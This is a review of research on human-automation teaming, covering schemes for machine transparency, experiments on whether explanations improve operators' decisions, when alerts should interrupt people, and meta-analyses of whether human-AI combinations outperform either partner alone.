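The word "transparency" can have two nearly opposite meanings. People sometimes call a computer system transparent because they can use it without noticing it, and sometimes because they can inspect it. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson specified the second meaning in the title of their 2020 survey, *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*.

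Researchers who agree on that meaning still disagree about whether transparency belongs to the interface or the operator. Chen and colleagues treat it as a quality of the interface. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defense department, defines it as the operator's awareness of what the agent is doing and intends to do. An engineer can check the interface by looking at it, but has to test operators to check their awareness. If the screen gives the reason for closing the dome and the astronomer doesn't read it, the system is transparent by the first definition but not the second. The first definition is easier to enforce in a contract, although the second is closer to what the buyer wants.

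The schemes also differ in what they include under transparency. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on planning tools in which transparency includes directability, adaptability and the ability to compare alternative solutions. McDermott and colleagues use all three ideas but put them in other categories. Under the earlier definition, a planning tool that explained itself perfectly but did not respond to the planner's corrections would not be fully transparent.

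Bhaskara also describes a 2013 scheme by Lyons, which divides what a robot should convey about itself into its purpose, task, analysis and environment. The task class covers the robot's current goals and progress, its capabilities and its tendency to make errors. The scheme has no separate class for the future. Lyons also includes what the robot knows about its operator, such as whether the operator is tired. McDermott and colleagues treat this knowledge as part of common ground.

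Two schemes can classify even a small detail, such as the age of information, differently. In an experiment with RoboLeader, software that recommends routes for a convoy, researchers added the age of a report to its explanation, for example that the warning of dense fog ahead was an hour old. They treated this as additional reasoning, which is level 2 of the SAT model. The MITRE guide lists the requirement to show when information was last updated under calibrated trust.

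### Five features under three schemes

The table classifies five features under the MITRE guide, the SAT model and coactive design. McDermott and colleagues classified the features in the MITRE column themselves. The other two columns are based on each scheme's definitions, so some entries are open to argument.

| Feature | MITRE guide | SAT model | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telescope reports that it is closing its dome because of high wind, which it predicts will continue | Observability (what the automation is doing) | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Observability and predictability |
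| A progress bar shows how far the software has got with a plan | Observability | Level 1 | Observability |
| An "armed" light shows that the autopilot will begin a descent when the plane reaches the glide path | Predictability | Level 1 | Predictability |
| A planner can drill down into a plan to see how much weight each factor received | Observability (what the automation is doing) | Level 2 | Predictability |
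| A notice gives the system's past accuracy in dry weather and in rain | Observability (system reliability); a similar notice is under calibrated trust | Level 2 or 3 | Probably predictability |

The schemes agree only about the progress bar. They would no longer agree if the bar also estimated when the software would finish, because that estimate would be a projection, which is level 3.

The armed light is entirely about the future, but the SAT model puts it at level 1 because that level includes intentions and proposed actions. Level 3 covers their consequences, so a level 3 display would show the pilot where the descent will take the plane, or how likely the landing is to succeed.

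The drill-down is under predictability in coactive design because of a field study in which scientists working with a robot in the desert were unsure why it had made certain decisions. Johnson and colleagues treat this as a problem of predicting the robot's behavior, apparently because someone who knows why a machine made one decision can better guess the next. The placement is debatable, since the drill-down also shows what the machine knows about the task, which is part of their definition of observability.

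Past accuracy is the hardest feature to classify. Johnson and colleagues do not discuss it, but operators need to know roughly how often a system succeeds before they can rely on it in their plans, which suggests that past accuracy belongs under predictability. If the accuracy figure appeared as a warning when it started to rain, it could also count as directability.

### Which design decisions depend on the scheme?

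A designer using the SAT model would check whether every message explains what is happening, why, and what will happen next. For the telescope, this check would quickly show that a notice reading only "dome closing" leaves out the reason and what comes next. The MITRE guide has requirements that would reveal the same gap, but the designer has to find them among the 14 under observability and choose to apply them.

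The SAT model lets the designer split the dome message into parts. If the astronomer has only seconds to react, the screen could show that the dome is closing and is likely to stay closed, and keep the wind readings one click away. The guide treats the whole message as one example of one requirement, so it is less help in deciding which parts to show first.

The classifications differ in whether they pair a message with a control for the operator. Suppose the wind gauge is faulty and the astronomer is in the middle of an observation that cannot be repeated. The message is of little use unless the astronomer can stop the dome from closing. McDermott and colleagues require that the operator be able to redirect the telescope if it starts to close the dome, but they put this requirement in a different category, directability, so a team assigned to work on transparency alone might never see it.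 In coactive design, the same analysis produces both the message and the control.

The MITRE guide lists progress among the things to show, so a designer needs a reason to leave it out, whereas under coactive design the designer needs a reason to include it. A progress bar is worth the space if a planner is waiting for the route before briefing a convoy. If nobody's next step depends on it, the bar may only be a distraction.

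To test a display using the MITRE guide, a tester can check that it shows the required information. With the SAT model, the tester can ask the operator what the telescope is doing, why, and whether the dome will open again tonight. With coactive design, the tester can give the operator a task, such as faking a bad wind reading to see whether the operator notices it and stops the dome in time. This last test is the most expensive, but it is the only one that would catch a display that operators fully understand but cannot act on.

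A project can combine several schemes. It could take its candidate features from the MITRE guide, use coactive design to decide which of them the operators need, and check the wording of each message against the SAT levels. The full coactive analysis may be too much work for a small project, which could reasonably limit it to tasks where a misunderstanding could hurt someone or wreck the mission.

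## Does showing operators more about a machine improve trust and performance?

Advocates of transparency predict that operators who can see what a machine is doing, and why, will accept its advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Experiments support this for some tasks, especially deciding whether to accept a recommendation. On other tasks, the extra information made no difference, slowed people down or made them more likely to accept bad advice.

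### The multi-vehicle experiments

The best-known early support came from an experiment that Mercado and colleagues published in 2016. Participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions with help from a software agent, which offered two plans and recommended Plan A, sometimes wrongly. They had to compare the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, then accept the recommendation or choose Plan B.

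The simplest display showed only the plan. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a diagram whose wedges stood for factors such as speed. The fullest display also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle. The table shows how often participants made the right decision, based on Bhaskara's figures.

| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
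|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing participants the machine's reasons improved their decisions both when its advice was right and when it was wrong. Also showing its uncertainty made almost no difference when the advice was right but greatly improved decisions when it was wrong, probably because it prompted participants to question the recommended plan. They took no longer to decide and reported no higher workload.

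Stowers and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which some displays also showed a prediction of how well each plan would succeed. In early results from 2016, participants accepted correct advice most often with the fullest display, but the researchers did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) lists this experiment, published in full in 2020, and Mercado's among those in which extra information made people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

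Even in this early period, more information did not always help. Wright and colleagues (2016) had participants guide a convoy with RoboLeader, the route-planning software. Participants accepted fewer bad recommendations when RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When it also gave the age of the report, the improvement disappeared. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared, and when participants were unsure, they apparently accepted the software's recommendation.

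### Better decisions or just more agreement?

Researchers in Australia have since run many versions of the vehicle task. In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with a simple display and half with a fuller one. On each mission the software recommended one of two vehicles, and it was right three times out of four. The simple display showed how much travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery each counted. The fuller one also showed which conditions, such as rain, the software had taken into account and their predicted effect on each plan. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more.

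*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) compared high transparency with medium transparency. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with high transparency and 18 seconds with medium. Rated workload was also slightly lower with high transparency (53.0 against 57.6), but trust did not change.

An improvement in operators' accuracy can hide a greater tendency to agree with the machine. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reviews two sets of experiments, by Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) and Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which extra information mostly helped people accept correct advice and did less to help them reject wrong advice. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), extra information made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling good advice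 from bad.

For example, suppose software is right in 90 cases out of 100. A new display raises the share of correct advice that operators accept from 76 to 87 percent, but lowers the share of wrong advice they reject from 55 to 45 percent. Operators now make about 83 right decisions instead of 74, but they also accept one more bad recommendation in every 100 cases. If that recommendation sends a convoy into an ambush, the harm could easily outweigh the gain.

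People may also treat an explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that with more transparency, participants checked less and decided faster but made no fewer errors.

One possible remedy is to let operators ask for the extra information. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), participants who could choose their display asked for the fuller one on 41 percent of missions, and more often on missions they thought were difficult. They didn't ask for it on most missions, which is a reason not to show it permanently. However, an operator who doesn't realize a mission is difficult may not ask for it.

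### Why do the reviews disagree?

Three syntheses of the evidence on transparency reached different conclusions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found a promising effect. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) calculated a large effect. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found little evidence that transparency works as a general design principle.

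| Review | Studies | Outcomes | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Situation awareness, workload and performance, but not trust | Comparison in words, by type of task | Benefits, usually without added workload, when people respond to proposals or supervise |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Performance, workload, trust and situation awareness | Meta-analysis | A large benefit to accuracy and a medium one to speed |
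| Rajabiyazdi | 46 eligible, ten of them in the main published analysis | Task performance | Meta-analysis | No firm conclusion that transparency improves performance on average |

The three reviews used different studies. Van de Merwe's team searched for peer-reviewed experiments on safety-critical work published between 2000 and January 2021. Of 1,714 search results, they kept 17 papers, the oldest from 2014. Many of the papers left out the statistics needed to calculate an average effect, so the team based its conclusions on comparing the findings in words, although one experiment had 10 participants and another had 176.

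A meta-analysis calculates a weighted average of the effects found in separate experiments. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarizes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, including Wickens. That meta-analysis covered both normal operation and automation failures, and counted several different things as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works. An average across such different things can be large even if some of them have no effect.

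Sargent's team also found that transparency made people depend more on automation. That alone will improve accuracy when the automation outperforms the person. So part of the large benefit may come from people agreeing more often with good software rather than judging its advice better.

Rajabiyazdi was stricter about what to combine, accepting only randomized experiments and grouping them by how many types of information they added, so that she would not compare a display that adds one type with one that adds five. For each experiment she calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the average results with and without the information, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

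She also assumed that the true effect varies between experiments, which seems realistic given how much the tasks differ. If it does, the average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular system. An engineer needs the prediction interval, the range in which the effect on a new but comparable system will probably fall.

In an analysis of ten experiments, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. There may still be a modest benefit that ten varied experiments were too few to detect. Her analysis was also unfinished. She had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish successes but not failures. She also had not analyzed the results for trust, workload or situation awareness.

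Rajabiyazdi's doubts also came from her own experiment. She asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with advice from a machine learning program. The program explained its advice with a graph of the factors it had used, a set of decision rules, or both. She found no evidence that explaining the advice improved performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the program.

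The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. Sargent's team asked whether people do better on average with extra information, and Rajabiyazdi asked whether comparable additions reliably help. Extra information could raise the average without reliably helping if a few kinds help a lot. An engineer deciding whether to add a particular panel would learn more from experiments on similar panels than from either average.

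### Two kinds of information about ships

Experiments on avoiding collisions at sea suggest that the kind of information matters. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations of two levels of complexity. Four displays showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

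Navigators who saw more information about the system had better situation awareness and no more workload. Complex traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but the extra information canceled out this effect. However, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided when the display also showed its reasoning, so the researchers advise caution in time-critical applications.

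Pharmer and colleagues gave students a simpler task, steering a simulated ship past another with advice from a program called Caskade. In an earlier experiment, students had often ignored correct advice to turn left, because the rules of the road favor turning right and passing behind the other ship. Pharmer's team told 72 new students that Caskade took these rules into account. The students followed correct advice to turn left 61 percent of the time, up from 48 percent.

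The comparison can't separate the apparent benefit of explaining the algorithm from the effect of its new advice, because the researchers had also changed the algorithm, which had previously ignored the rules. The two groups of students also took part in different experiments.

In a further experiment with 56 students, half saw a percentage showing how confident Caskade was. Those who saw it followed Caskade's advice 75 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the others, and steered no more safely. Neither difference was statistically significant. The percentages may have been too uninformative. They ranged only from 65 to 80 percent, while Caskade's accuracy ranged from 59 percent on the hardest problems to 100 percent on the easiest, so students could not tell from the percentages that the advice on the easiest problems was always right.

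Confidence ratings did not help in the 2024 vehicle experiment either. Some students saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, which cancelled out the benefit. Ratings like these give operators a reason to doubt advice but no information about what to check.

### Does transparency raise trust?

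The results for trust are inconsistent even when operators see similar information. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) had participants monitor the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers. Trust rose when the display gave the robot's reasons, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Students trusted the more transparent software more in the 2024 vehicle experiment, but not in Gegoff's.

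Trust is also a poor predictor of whether people follow a machine's advice. Among the 72 students in Pharmer's study, the correlation between trusting Caskade and following its advice was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth (0.45²) of the variation in how often students followed the advice.

### The Army aviator experiment

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, they concluded that transparent displays increased workload, and recommended opaque ones as the default for demanding flights. Their conclusion is the one most at odds with the usual advice.

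Each aviator did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: putting out warning lights within five seconds, retuning a radio when they heard their call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel to keep two tanks near a set level. Software could take over any of the jobs. The researchers set it to score about 80 percent (85 percent for tracking), similar to or slightly better than a novice, so handing over every job was not always wise.

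The software estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of current tasks, not from heart rate or other body signals. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software selected a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower limit, the software selected one to return to the aviator. Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two handoff methods.

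The "transparent" display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the software would act. The panel also let the aviator adjust, to some extent, how the software made decisions. The "opaque" display lacked this panel but kept the switches for automating each job, so aviators could still see something of the automation. They mainly lost the explanation of why the software would move work around. Because the panel added both information and controls, the experiment can't separate their effects.

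With voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest giving a job to the software, or green to suggest taking one back, and the aviator decided whether to do it. With forced handoffs, the software moved the jobs itself, and the aviator could neither refuse a handoff nor start one.

Vogl and colleagues used ten measures of workload, including questionnaires, pupil size, heart rhythm and task scores. They also used ten measures of situation awareness and a set of trust measures, including how long aviators looked at jobs the software was doing. They combined each set statistically. An interaction in the table means the effect of the display depended on the handoff method.

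| Outcome | Display | Handoff method | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | p = .002, η² = .35 | p = .205, η² = .07 | p = .006, η² = .29 |
| Situation awareness | p = .005, η² = .29 | p < .001, η² = .58 | p = .012, η² = .24 |
| Trust | p = .098, η² = .11 | p = .002, η² = .34 | p = .131, η² = .10 |

The p value of .002 means that if the display had no effect on workload, a difference at least this large would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 such experiments. Researchers conventionally treat values below .05 as significant, so the display's effect on workload was significant but its effect on trust was not.

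The symbol η², or eta squared, stands for the size of an effect as a share of variation. Here it is the variation due to the display, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation in how aviators responded to the display. It follows from the test statistic, F, which was 12.52 for workload, and from the 23 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of aviators):

η² = F / (F + 23) = 12.52 / 35.52 = 0.35

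The display therefore accounted for about 35 percent of this variation. This does not mean that workload was 35 percent higher.

Vogl and colleagues judged the opaque display with voluntary handoffs to be the best combination, with lower workload, better situation awareness and higher trust. They judged the transparent display with forced handoffs to be the worst. But the averages they report support only some of these conclusions. In the table, higher is better for everything except self-rated workload. The researchers reversed the sign of some scores for their analysis, but the table shows them with their original signs.

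| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Fuel score | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
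| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably between the displays. Vogl and colleagues write that both were worse with the transparent display, but their averages show that both were better. The combined test can't resolve this because it shows only that the displays differed, without indicating which was more demanding. The aviators rated their workload about the same with either display.

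The results for situation awareness have a similar problem. Comprehension was better with the opaque display. The researchers say projection was better too, but aviators averaged about 0.63 for projection with the transparent display and 0.29 with the opaque one. Either the averages or the interpretation must be wrong. Until Vogl's team clears this up, the experiment is weak evidence that transparency increases workload, and not a good reason for engineers to remove information from a cockpit.

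The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger because the averages support the conclusions. Aviators who controlled the handoffs scored about 69 on the radio task, compared with 44 for forced handoffs, and did better on comprehension with both displays. Some of the comprehension gain may come from the test itself, because one question asked which jobs the software had recently done, and people probably remember this better if they made the handoffs themselves.

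The evidence on trust is weaker. When handoffs were voluntary, aviators spent less time watching the fuel task while the software ran it, which the researchers took as a sign of trust. This was the only individual trust measure that differed reliably (p = .049), and the trust questionnaire showed no reliable difference. Because the software got a fifth of its work wrong, watching it less could also be a sign of complacency.

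Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that real displays are not simply transparent or opaque, and that a desktop simulator lacks the motion and stakes of flight. Ten-minute sessions are also too short to show how trust develops. They suggest offering explanations on demand or during training, and reserving forced handoffs for emergencies. This advice is sensible but does not depend on their finding about workload.

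### When does transparency help, and when does it cost?

The type of task explains some of the disagreement. van de Merwe and colleagues found the clearest benefits in six studies where people responded to a machine's proposals. Most of those that measured accuracy found that extra information improved it, and none found an increase in workload. Results were also fairly positive in five studies where people supervised a machine and sometimes took over. Results were unclear in the remaining six, where people only watched, so the extra information had little chance to improve their performance.

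The information also has to be relevant to the operator's decision. A student choosing between two vehicles benefits from knowing that rain will slow one of them. An aviator trying to retune a radio has little use for a graph of their own workload. The graph might help them decide whether to hand over a job, but with forced handoffs they didn't have that choice. The age of a fog report can help an operator choose a route, but only if they know how quickly fog clears.

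Participants in the vehicle experiments may have done better with the fuller displays because the software did some of their work, rather than because they understood the software. These displays worked out how conditions such as rain would affect each plan, which participants would otherwise have had to do themselves.

Clutter is another likely drawback, especially when the information has its own screen. Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in three nuclear control room experiments, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe. In two of them, additions to the displays included showing the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled. Operators responded to problems faster and reported less workload. In the other experiment, separate displays tracked software that was running the whole plant, and operators detected fewer problems than without those displays. The separate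 displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant, but the automation was also much more powerful in that experiment, so the layout may not be the only cause.

Time pressure makes clutter worse, but transparency does not always slow operators down. It slowed the ship navigators, whose task was to understand the system, because they had more to understand. It sped up the students choosing vehicles, probably because reading a result is quicker than calculating it. Designers can therefore check whether a message saves the operator a step or adds one, and should probably delay messages that add a step until the operator has time to read them.

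Laboratory tasks may exaggerate the benefits and drawbacks of showing operators more. Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe's review used students or other people without expertise in the job, and an explanation may teach a student something that a professional already knows. The software in these experiments is also wrong unusually often, for example a quarter of the time in the 2024 vehicle experiment. If a real system is wrong once in a thousand recommendations, operators have much less reason to keep reading its explanations and may have stopped by the time it makes a mistake.

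For the operator searching for earthquake survivors, the most promising use of transparency is to mark on the picture what the software took for a person, because the operator has to approve or reject that sighting. The display could explain how the software divides the city among the drones only when the operator asks. The design team should then test the display with both real and false sightings, and count how many false ones operators approve.

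## How can a machine support human thinking, and do teams then perform better?

McDermott and colleagues use the term augmented cognition for features that help operators with the work itself, whereas transparency gives them information about the machine. Augmented cognition features direct people's attention to problems and help them explore possible solutions. They also include adaptability, which largely means changing who does what when conditions change.

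### What an alert should contain

The MITRE guide has 16 requirements for directing attention. Nine specify what deserves an alert, such as departures from the plan, broken constraints and automation failures. One of these requires a warning when people are likely to make a mistake. In the guide's example, a part that fails only once in ten years has broken and is complicated to remove, so the software prompts the maintainer to review the procedure. Another requires the software to mention information it left out. For instance, a cockpit assistant recommending a flight path adds that it did not consider the wind.

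An alert is more useful if it gives the consequence as well as the event. In one of the guide's examples, an autonomous ground vehicle reports a missing bridge and adds that it will not reach its target on time.

To see how early such an alert has to come, suppose a convoy leaves at 2:00 a.m. to deliver fuel by 6:00. After an hour, the road forks. The bridge road takes two more hours and the ridge road takes three, so the convoy will be on time either way. But if the drivers don't learn that the bridge is gone until they reach it at 4:00, they have to drive an hour back to the fork and take the ridge road, and the fuel arrives at 8:00, two hours late.

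The commander therefore needs the alert before 3:00, with enough time to radio the drivers. If a message at 2:45 reports only that the bridge is out, the commander has to work out what this means for the convoy. A better message would add that the convoy must take the ridge road at 3:00 or arrive two hours late. In a similar example in the guide, a digital assistant calculates the latest moment for a decision and marks it on the mission timeline.

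The system can show further detail only when the operator asks for it. In one of the guide's examples, a space operator gets a short notice when an adversary's satellite leaves its usual pattern, and can then open a comparison with the satellite's normal behavior. Alerts should go only to people who can use them. An Army planner whom McDermott's team interviewed did not want the software to alert the entire staff to a changed order that affected only one section.

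### Interrupting at the right moment

Even a useful alert can do harm if it arrives while someone is concentrating. McDermott and colleagues describe an assistant that helps an operator through a life-critical procedure. It alerts the operator immediately if they miss a critical step, but holds new sensor information for two minutes, until the procedure is over.

The assistant has to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of interrupting. Waiting two minutes to report a missed step could be fatal. The same delay probably makes little difference for a routine sensor update, and announcing the update immediately might cause the operator to miss a step. If the sensor detects a fire, the assistant should interrupt.

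Software can fairly easily determine whether a person is busy when the work follows a checklist, because it can track which step comes next and when the procedure will end. The guide requires such a "model of human work". For less structured work, software has to infer this from indirect signs.

Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of programmers. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional developers doing their normal work. An AI assistant offered unrequested suggestions for improving their code on 229 occasions. Developers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions that came just after they had committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project), but dismissed 62 percent of those that came mid-task, for example after they had declined one of the assistant's edits.

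These figures do not isolate the effect of timing. The assistant offered to review finished code after a commit, but offered an explanation or an alternative after a declined edit. These offers also appeared in different parts of the screen. Developers who had just rejected the assistant's work may also have had little interest in more help from it. Developers took 45 seconds on average to interpret well-timed unrequested suggestions and 101 seconds to interpret help they had asked for, but they may have asked for help with harder problems.

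*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study that better separates timing from content. Its 18 users accepted identical suggestions three times more often at moments they considered appropriate, such as after expressing frustration, than at inappropriate ones, such as mid-task. However, the users judged the timing themselves, and someone who welcomes a suggestion may be more inclined to approve of its timing.

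The end of a subtask seems to be a good time to interrupt. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) analyzed 398 occasions on which an AI programming assistant offered help unasked. Programmers engaged with 53 percent of the offers and ignored 35 percent, and the other 12 percent disrupted their work. Offers at the boundaries between tasks worked best, but treating every finished block of code as a boundary produced too many messages. Idle time was a poor signal for when to interrupt, because programmers who stopped typing were often thinking hard about a problem.

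The right moment also depends on the person's experience, because a pause that gives a beginner time to finish can annoy someone who already knows the task. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested an assistant that guides people through everyday procedures step by step. One of the 20 participants was still scooping peanut butter when the assistant announced that the step was finished. Another, who had done the task before, disliked waiting for instructions on a short, simple step.

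An eye tracker offers more direct evidence of what someone has missed. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 military students commanded a simulated mission in which three drones protected a convoy. When something critical happened, such as the loss of a drone, the software waited three seconds. It then showed a warning message, a change of color or a blinking box only if the student had not looked at the relevant part of the map display.

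Each student completed one session with these cues and one without, in varying order, and performed significantly better with them. In interviews afterward, 88 percent had not noticed the cues. This is encouraging, because a cue that people barely notice is unlikely to disrupt their work. However, an eye tracker shows only where someone looked, so the software would not have cued a student who looked at the symbol for a lost drone without understanding that part of the route was now unwatched.

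These studies support holding routine messages until a natural break, but most measured whether people accepted or liked the help, not whether its timing improved their work. Jei's team did measure performance, but compared cues with no cues rather than early cues with late ones. Engineers still have to find the best interval between an event and an alert by testing on the particular job.

### Exploring options: a supply plan

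After an alert identifies a problem, the operator has to decide what to do. According to the guide, software should work fast enough for people to try several ideas, and the options it offers should differ in ways that matter. For a convoy, these might be taking the bridge road, taking the ridge road or splitting the vehicles between them, rather than leaving by the same road at 2:00 or 2:10.

Army planners do much of this by hand. Dominguez and colleagues interviewed six experts in wargaming, in which planners test a course of action by working through how the enemy might respond. One expert said it was difficult to picture several possible enemy plans at once. The team turned such comments into short statements of need. For example, a planning officer should be able to see the different ways the enemy could react, and the system should show how likely each one is so that the officer can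 decide how long to spend preparing for it.

Suppose a planner uses such a tool the day before the fuel convoy leaves. The planner first tells the software what it must not change. The fuel depot cannot move, and the trucks will not be ready before 2:00 a.m. McDermott and colleagues call this plan locking, and it keeps the software from wasting the planner's time on impossible plans. The planner can also mark an area where the convoy must stay hidden.

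The guide then describes three ways for software to broaden the planner's thinking, which suit different stages of the work:

- **Seeding** gives the planner an initial analysis to start from. The software shows both roads on a map, with travel times, fuel needs and places where the enemy could see the convoy.
- **Reminding** suggests other possibilities as the analysis progresses. While the planner compares the two roads, the software points out that the enemy could destroy the bridge, and that a helicopter could carry some of the fuel.
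- **Critiquing** points out alternatives once a plan has taken shape. The planner has chosen the bridge road, and the software suggests a version of the plan in which a drone checks the bridge at 2:30, half an hour before the convoy reaches the fork.

The planner can also ask "what if" questions. If the planner removes the bridge from the map, the software shows that the ridge road will still get the fuel there on time, provided the drivers learn about the bridge before the fork. One planner told McDermott's team that a dry creek bed may become impassable after three days of rain. If the ridge road crosses such a creek, the planner can use that local knowledge to add rain to the scenario, and the software will calculate that the backup route fails too. The plan then needs another backup, such as the helicopter.

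Seeding can conflict with another requirement in the guide, that people can generate solutions independently of the automation. A planner who has already seen the software's analysis is no longer thinking independently. Critiquing avoids this problem because the planner has a plan before the software comments on it. The guide bases all three methods on a 2005 conference paper by David Woods and does not discuss which is most likely to bias the user.

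### Do people and machines do better together?

McDermott and colleagues write that adding automation can produce better performance than either people or automation alone. The support is useful to people if the team outperforms people working without it, but performance alone justifies the combination only if the team also outperforms the machine.

In *Examining the Effects of Cognitive Assistive Agents on Team Coordination* (Begerowski, Waldherr and colleagues, 2022), pairs of students assembled three carts from toy tubes, connectors and wheels. One student could handle blue parts and the other red ones, so they had to cooperate. A robot arm put kits of parts on a conveyor. In the low-autonomy condition, the machine did only this. In the high-autonomy condition, it also appeared to monitor the team's progress through cameras, and it sent the next kit as the students were finishing the current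 one.

An experimenter in another room was actually doing the monitoring. In early results from seven teams, the four with the more capable assistant worked faster and made fewer errors than the three without it. They also reported slightly more implicit coordination, which means anticipating each other's needs without having to ask. The researchers reported no significance tests, and seven teams are too few for a firm conclusion. A human experimenter may also judge progress better than a real system would. The assistant plausibly helped by choosing parts and keeping track of progress, which let the students concentrate on building.

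*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides much stronger evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

They distinguished between augmentation, when people and AI together beat people alone, and synergy, when they beat either one alone. On average, they found augmentation but no synergy, and the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

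*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and found the same pattern. AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new experiments appear. The table uses the results as of October 26, 2026.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
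| Evidence | 370 results from 74 papers | 1,955 results from 420 papers, of which 171 results also tested AI alone |
| Combination compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals in the last row overlap, so the table does not show that combinations have become worse. In the 2026 analysis, removing eight unusual experiments also reduced the loss to 0.20. But there is no sign that generative AI has solved the problem. Peer review takes time, so many of these experiments probably tested weaker models than those on sale in late 2026.

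In the 2024 analysis, results varied widely with the type of task and whether the people or the AI were stronger. Human-AI combinations did better than either partner alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). They also did worse than the better partner alone on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero.

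Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative ability with an earlier set of experiments that used an equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 88 percent of the time on the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95 percent on the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which to believe could reach those scores. The people classifying birds came close, but those judging reviews did worse than they would have by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly.

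If so, better AI could make synergy harder to achieve, because the AI will more often be the stronger partner. A human reviewer may then lower average accuracy. The reviewer may still be worth having if the law requires one, or if they catch the few errors that would do the most harm, since all errors count equally towards average accuracy.

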